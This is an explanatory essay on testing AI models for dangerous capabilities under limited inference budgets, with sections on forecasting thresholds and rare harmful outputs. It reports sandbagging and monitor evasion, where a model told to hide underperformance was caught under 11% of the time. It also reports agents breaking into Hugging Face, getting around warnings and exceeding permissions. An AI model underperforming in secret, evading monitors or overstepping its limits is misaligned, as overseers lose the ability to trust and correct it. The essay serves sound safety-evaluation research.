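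These restrictions matter more as runs get longer. At the speed and cost of Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range, a tester who could run only one attempt at a time would complete three in a week, for about $1,300. Three failures would be weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Running 20 attempts at once would solve this, but it requires 20 times the access. In this case, the company's limits on use are a bigger obstacle than the cost.

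Building the tests can cost far more than running them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious, unpublished flaws. Each such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers sell them. Even $50,000 would pay for more than 100 of Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models had similar limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had about a week in April to test two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The released version differed slightly from both, so SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on it. AISI examined whether Astra could avoid monitoring, but it did not have time to complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, where long runs matter most.

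Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that test periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers in that position can't easily ask for a month of access and a billion tokens per task.

More time would not fix everything. Chan also warned that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it holds back on its own. But if a model did hold back, its score could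 level off well below its real ability, and a larger budget would not reveal the difference.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues that testing just before public release is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Earlier tests would help with that danger, but they would measure an unfinished model, so someone would still have to test the released version at a large inference budget.

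### What has led developers to test again

In practice, developers have run new tests when they released something new. OpenAI added results to the Astra card on 29 September, 26 days after first publishing it, because it was launching "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. Dots use Astra but have a new setting that controls how long they work, so OpenAI repeated some tests of Astra's behaviour with time budgets from four minutes to a simulated year.

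Astra was not more likely to try to get around warnings when it had more time. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. However, OpenAI notes that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower figure may only mean that it did less. In a test with a series of tasks, the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe.

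These tests measure whether an agent behaves well over a long period, not what it can do with more compute. An agent could respect every warning for a year while becoming much better at finding software flaws. A developer that launches a longer-running product needs to test both behavior and capability.

Meta bases some of its testing on how people can access the model. Its Contemplating report covers CB-1 and CB-2, the two categories of chemical and biological harm that Meta considered most relevant to a chat service. Meta thought the mode might show similar risks in the remaining category, CB-3, but postponed the full assessment until future deployments called for it. When Meta released a later version to software developers, it focused its tests on developer access. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that outside developers can build their own scaffolds with this access, and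 treats the results as a conservative upper bound on the added risk from all of the model's products.

That is a sensible way to choose which product to test, because developers get the widest range of tools. But the results are an upper bound only if Meta's scaffold and budget are as good as any its customers will use. Poetiq and Land both set ARC-AGI records that beat the model makers' own high-budget modes, which suggests that a company can't assume its own setup is the best.

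All these tests followed a launch, but a released model can also become more useful between launches, as outsiders build better scaffolds and token prices fall. A company that tests again only when it launches something may not notice either change for months. The delay may be short for a company's best model because new models arrive so often, but older models can stay in use long after the company has released newer ones.

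A company could also use the yearly framework update that SB 53 requires to raise its test budgets, though revising a framework is not the same as retesting a released model. In the EU, the Commission has the power to evaluate models, so it could test one at a larger budget without waiting for the developer to launch a new product.

### Do fixed-budget tests go out of date?

In *The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Caparelli Piochi argues that fixed-budget test results become outdated once people use the model at a larger budget. He gives the example of a hacking agent whose base model scores below the danger level when tested alone at a standard budget. Once the model can run code and search the web, it can map a target, try attacks and look up newly published flaws.

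The safety reports support part of this argument. GPT-5.5's biochemistry score did not apply to GPT-5.5 Pro, and AISI's cyber results for GPT-5.5 were still rising when the tokens ran out. But the example does not match how OpenAI tested Astra, which had tools, helper agents and more than a day to work. OpenAI also plotted Astra's success on ExploitGym against the number of tokens it used. The biology questions fit the description of testing at one fixed budget better than the cyber tests do.

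Fixed-budget tests can characterise a model that later gets a larger budget if its score has already levelled off, as it had on HealthBench, so Caparelli Piochi also goes too far in claiming that they "cannot characterise" such a model. An old result becomes misleading about a threshold when the model scored below it, the score was still rising at the test's limit, and users can afford a larger budget. Astra's self-improvement classification could become too low in this way, but its cyber classification can't, because it is already at the highest level.

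He proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would work well for a product like Contemplating, where Meta controls the settings. Under his proposal, Meta would have run any hacking tests at the mode's full budget instead of assuming that the ordinary model's results still applied.

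The proposal works less well for agents. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. A limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task, and a customer who pays by the token can always make another call. No setting defines the largest budget for these uses, so a tester has to estimate how much an attacker would be willing to spend. The proposal is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control the computers they run on. For those models, he asks only that developers disclose the information in the documents they publish with the model.

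Someone would also have to check that the declarations are true. Caparelli Piochi suggests signed specifications and logs that an auditor could inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more ambitious option, FlexHEG, in which computing hardware would record its own use and could prove that certain operations had not taken place. FlexHEG might make it possible to verify limits on inference, but it is still at an early design stage. The paper also concludes that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Until they do, outsiders will mostly have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish to learn the inference budget behind a safety result.

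## Forecasting when a released model will cross a risk threshold

Safety testers normally check whether a model can do some dangerous thing. If the model's score keeps rising with compute, the result depends on the budget, and nobody can test every budget. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Under this elicitation standard, testers only have to find what a certain kind of attacker could get from the model by a certain date, rather than the most it could ever do.

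A forecaster still has to choose which attacker to consider, since attackers differ in budget and skill. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) estimates that tests for catastrophic risks typically cost less than $100, whereas a state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025, and acknowledge that a developer may fail to anticipate everything such a group could do.

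### From a curve to a date

The forecast needs three inputs. The capability curve gives the number of tokens the model needs to reach the threshold, the price of compute converts that number into a cost, and an attacker's budget determines whether the attacker can pay it now or has to wait for prices to fall.

AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the risk threshold is a 50% success rate on some set of attack tasks, and that this rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget.

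Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or 1.40 orders of magnitude, and adds 25 points, or 17.9 points per tenfold increase. The model needs another 20 points to reach the threshold, which at that rate takes 1.12 orders of magnitude, or about 13 times as many tokens. The line therefore reaches 50% near 656 million tokens.

AISI paid about $0.85 per million tokens when it ran Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. At that price, a run of 50 million tokens costs about $43 and a run of 656 million costs about $558. If the price falls by the same factor every year, an attacker with a smaller budget has to wait

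years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

For an attacker who will pay $558 per run, the model crosses the threshold on the day it is released. An attacker who will pay $43 per run has to wait about 13 months if prices fall tenfold a year, or about 8 months if they fall fiftyfold a year.

The attacker may also be able to spend less by repeating a shorter run. If the model had a 30% chance of success on every task, two independent runs of 50 million tokens would succeed at least once 51% of the time, for about $85 in total. On a real set of tasks, the chance of success would vary from task to task, so a second run would add less. The cost of one long run can still overstate what an attacker with a reliable way to check results would have to pay.

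### How the shape of the curve changes the answer

Two measurements cannot show whether the curve is straight, so the table compares the straight line with three S-shaped (logistic) curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. All four pass through 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The waiting times are for an attacker willing to spend what a 50-million-token run costs today.

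| Curve | Tokens needed for 50% | Wait if prices fall tenfold a year | Wait if prices fall fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 656 million | 13 months | 8 months |
| S-shaped, levels off at 100% | 184 million | 7 months | 4 months |
| S-shaped, levels off at 60% | 434 million | 11 months | 7 months |
| S-shaped, levels off at 40% | never | never | never |

More tests at small budgets would hardly help to tell these curves apart. At 10 million tokens, the curves predict scores between 13% and 17.5%, so a tester would need over a thousand runs to separate some of them reliably. At 200 million tokens, the predictions range from 37% to 51%, so a few dozen runs beyond the original limit would help a forecaster more than hundreds below it.

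Even if the straight line is right, random error also makes the forecast uncertain. If the 30% came from 100 independent runs, the true rate could be from about 21% to 40%. If the 5% is held fixed, the line would then reach the threshold between 125 million and 17 billion tokens. With prices falling tenfold a year, the wait would be between five months and two and a half years.

Extending a straight line also eventually gives success rates above 100%. At $0.85 per million tokens, the rate for an attacker with $10 million is 126%. *When Agents Slow Down* found that most of its curves bent downwards within its range of budgets, but at different budgets on different benchmarks, so a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's bending point to another.

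### How fast prices fall

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. MIRI estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of benchmarks, falls about 73-fold a year. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall, but he presents this as a possibility rather than a measured trend. Results from AISI's Zero Energy range give a third, very rough figure. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models were released at most three months apart. A 2.6-fold fall every three months would be about 40-fold a year, but two models on one task can't establish a rate.

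This disagreement affects the forecast less than one might expect, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the yearly fall in price. On the straight line, the wait is 13 months if prices fall tenfold a year, 7 months if they fall 73-fold and a little over 3 months if they fall 10,000-fold. Changing the shape of the curve can turn a forecast of 7 months into a forecast that the model will never cross the threshold. A developer with limited money for research would probably gain more from improving the curve than from improving the price forecast.

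The forecast depends more on whether the falling cost is that of reaching a given score or of running one particular model. The cost of reaching a given score usually falls because of new models as well as cheaper hardware, and the two Astra models have different weights. The price of running one particular model may fall much more slowly, and a company that keeps its weights private can leave the price unchanged for as long as it offers the model. If the price fell only threefold a year, the attacker with $43 would wait 28 months.

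Which rate to use depends on the decision. If the question is what an attacker can do by next summer, it doesn't matter whether they use today's model or a cheaper successor. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model it has already released should use that model's price. Restricting the old model does little good once attackers can switch to a newer one that does the same job for less, and the newer one needs its own safety tests anyway.

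Changing scaffolds can lower costs suddenly. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a test in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. The attacker in the illustration needs only a 13-fold drop, so switching to a scaffold 33 times cheaper would immediately bring the dangerous run within the $43 budget. This assumes that the cheaper scaffold succeeds as often, which the difference in cost alone does not show.

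### Finding out from cheaper runs

Testing at the forecast budget would remove the need to extrapolate, but it is expensive. Running each of 100 tasks five times would cost about $21,000 at 50 million tokens per run and $279,000 at 656 million. For comparison, Hugging Face reports that the 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

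AISI is working on two ways to reduce this cost. One is to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. A tester who stops below this budget can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. If performance levels off at a low budget, as it did on HealthBench, the minimum is small. METR likewise says that when performance reliably levels off at low spending, a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes.

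The curve can rise again after a flat stretch, though. If a benchmark has no tasks that need between 100 million and a billion tokens, reach may appear to stop at 100 million even if the model could solve longer tasks. A minimum informative budget also applies only to the scaffold the tester used, because a better scaffold can raise a score that seemed to be levelling off, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

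AISI's other project is to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It has not published a tested method, but its existing results suggest one. Each task tends to become solvable over a fairly narrow range of budgets, so a forecaster could estimate that range separately for each unsolved task. The time a human needs for the task gives a rough first estimate of the range. AISI estimates, for example, that an agent needs billions of tokens for work that takes a human a week, though it has checked the relationship between human time and tokens only for hacking and software tasks.

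*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) uses measures of a model's general capability to estimate, for each category of task, where the model starts and how quickly it improves during a run. It then combines these estimates with the run so far to predict how much the next stretch of compute, and the rest of the budget, would add. The estimated response has an upper limit, which avoids absurd results like the 126% above. The method could help a tester decide which runs to continue, but a model with an unusual weakness might not follow the pattern of others with similar general scores.

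Testers can also save money by repeating evaluations fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. The savings could pay for a few much longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This costs little if the tester records when each success occurred, and it would let outsiders make their own forecasts.

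### Forecasting rare outputs

The forecasting method with the most detailed published tests deals with a different problem, which is that a developer may try a few thousand prompts before release while users later send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of prompts to predict the worst result in a much larger set.

For each prompt, the researchers measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so they could measure a chance of one in a million without generating a million answers. They then converted p to a score:

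ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then log S should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises:

log S = aψ + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set. To predict the worst of n prompts, they extended the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed.

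Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Under this method, it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. A test with 1,000 prompts might never produce the harmful answer, but the measured probabilities would already indicate the risk at larger scales.

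Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. Of these figures, Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, includes only the 86%.

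Most of these tests checked for one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers repeatedly sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. It has not been tested on attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers, or on prompt sets more than 1,000 times larger than the original.

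The method can also fail when the small set lacks an important kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. They also tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

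One proposal is to train the model so that its highest-risk outputs follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. The training changes the model's weights, so a developer would have to do it before release or release a new version.

Predicting success on long tasks is harder. Jones and colleagues could measure a tiny probability precisely from the model's token probabilities. Testers can't do this for an agent's attack, because it can succeed through countless different sequences of actions, and they usually see only a pass or a fail after paying for the whole run. A longer run also lets the agent learn from its failures and do things that no short run contained, whereas more prompts are only more draws from the same distribution. Testers might be able to use partial progress, such as the number of steps an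 agent completes on a cyber range, in place of the missing probability. But early progress can be a poor predictor of later progress, as it was when GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones.

The method is more useful for predicting how often safeguards will fail. A model may refuse almost every dangerous request and still comply with one prompt in a million. An attacker needs the model to comply and then succeed at the task, so a forecast should estimate the probability of each.

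### Projecting compute in safety tests

Brown argues in the slides that safety evaluations should project the effect of inference compute. Cerruti develops a proposal of this kind in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a post on Hugging Face. The proposal assumes an attacker who spends as much as the likely payoff justifies. This attacker can write many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve the attack, and spend more on attempts that look promising. Cerruti wants evaluations to estimate the risk at several levels of attacker effort, and developers to state the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

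In the illustration, a label might state that the model succeeds on about 31% of the attack tasks at $50 per run and about 49% at $500, assuming current prices and a basic scaffold. It should also mark the second figure as an extrapolation. A regulator would learn much more from this than from a statement that the model is below the threshold. The exact figures could also help attackers decide how much to spend, so a developer might give them only to regulators and outside testers.

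Even with labels, developers still need to run long tests. Brown points out that if a model works for months, the only way to know for sure how it will behave after a month is to run it for a month. But he also sees heavy spending on tests as a way to look ahead. A developer that spends $1 million testing its model today may learn which capabilities many people will be able to afford later, and have time to prepare.

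### Margins, re-tests and monitoring

A developer can allow for falling prices by testing at a larger budget than the attacker has today. The longer the result has to last, the larger that budget needs to be. If prices fall tenfold a year and the next test is a year away, the developer needs to test at ten times the attacker's current budget. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

| Time until next test | Prices fall tenfold a year | Prices fall 50-fold a year | Prices fall 73-fold a year |
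|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 7.1 times | 8.5 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 50 times | 73 times |

A developer that can't afford these tests could lower the score that counts as crossing the threshold. On the illustration's straight line, a tenfold price fall adds 17.9 points, so a developer that tests once a year should act at about 32% instead of 50%. With a fiftyfold fall, it should act at about 20%. The model's score of 30% is below the first of these lower thresholds but above the second. If the curve is S-shaped and approaches 100%, the developer should act at about 18% even with a tenfold fall.

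Frequent re-tests allow a smaller margin, and they can include scaffolds that didn't exist at release. A budget fixed in dollars will also buy more tokens each time as prices fall. But outside testers often lack the people and access that re-tests require, and Axios reports that soaring compute costs are adding to the pressure on them. A thorough test can become more expensive even if the price of a given result is falling, because new models can make use of much longer runs. Testing on a fixed schedule can also miss a sudden change, such as the ARC-AGI-2 results that Poetiq announced within days of a model's release.

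For this reason, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing released models again whenever new techniques appear. Developers could watch agent leaderboards, research papers, code repositories and social media for results that beat their own. This takes little effort and uses outsiders' work. But it works best for harmless benchmarks, where people want credit for a record, because someone who builds a better scaffold for criminal hacking will not post it on a leaderboard.

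Monitoring heavy use could catch some of those people. Goemans and colleagues say that cloud companies could, in principle, look for unusual amounts of inference compute, check who their customers are, or have software scan part of the activity for signs of misuse. A large amount of compute is a weak signal by itself, since the illustration's run of 656 million tokens is far smaller than the 10 billion that MirrorCode allows for rebuilding an ordinary program. Goemans and colleagues therefore favour combining signals. A sudden rise in compute together with suspicious content might justify a closer look, unless it fits the legitimate work of a verified customer. They acknowledge that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether this would be legal or commercially viable. Monitoring by cloud companies also can't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

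Jones and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with forecasting. A developer could keep measuring the highest-risk prompts that users send and update the forecast of when the first serious failure will occur. Because the data would come from real use, the forecast would depend less on whether the original test prompts were representative.

### Objections to forecasting

Some people object that the base model still sets a ceiling on capability. In the illustration, they expect the curve that levels off at 40%. They may be right about many models, but testers have to spend more than the usual budget to check. The ceiling also doesn't always keep a weaker model behind a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using about twice as many tokens.

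A more serious problem is that extrapolation is unreliable. The same two measurements are consistent with the model crossing the threshold in four months and with it never doing so. Goemans and colleagues concede that safety decisions can't yet rest on forecasts. They consider forecasting most promising for inference compute, where researchers have found regular patterns, and much less promising for new scaffolds or access to secret data. However, a developer that makes no forecast and keeps relying on an old test is in effect assuming that capability won't rise with more compute and that prices will stay constant, which is often the least plausible assumption. A sensible compromise is to use forecasts to decide when to test again and at what budget, but not to declare a model safe.

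Cost and safeguards stop most would-be attackers. The actor-based standard already accounts for cost, which can be very low. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that about $36 of computing could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by over 40%. The article also discusses fine-tuning, so some of that gain may come from changed weights. A risk threshold is used to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so a developer can't cite those safeguards as the reason the model is below it. Safeguards do belong in an estimate of the remaining risk, along with a forecast of how often they will fail.

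Margins can be too wide. If a margin allows for a state's $10 million budget, a two-year horizon and better scaffolds, almost any model whose curve is still rising would count as dangerous, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between models. Developers would then have to restrict models that pose little risk or, more likely, would start to ignore the margin. Choosing the attacker and the date from a realistic account of the threat, before seeing the scores, helps prevent this. It also helps if the margin first triggers a longer test, with restrictions only if that test confirms the forecast. In the illustration, a model that scores 30% at 50 million tokens would get a set of runs at 656 million. These would cost $279,000, a small sum for a frontier developer, and would show which curve the model is on.
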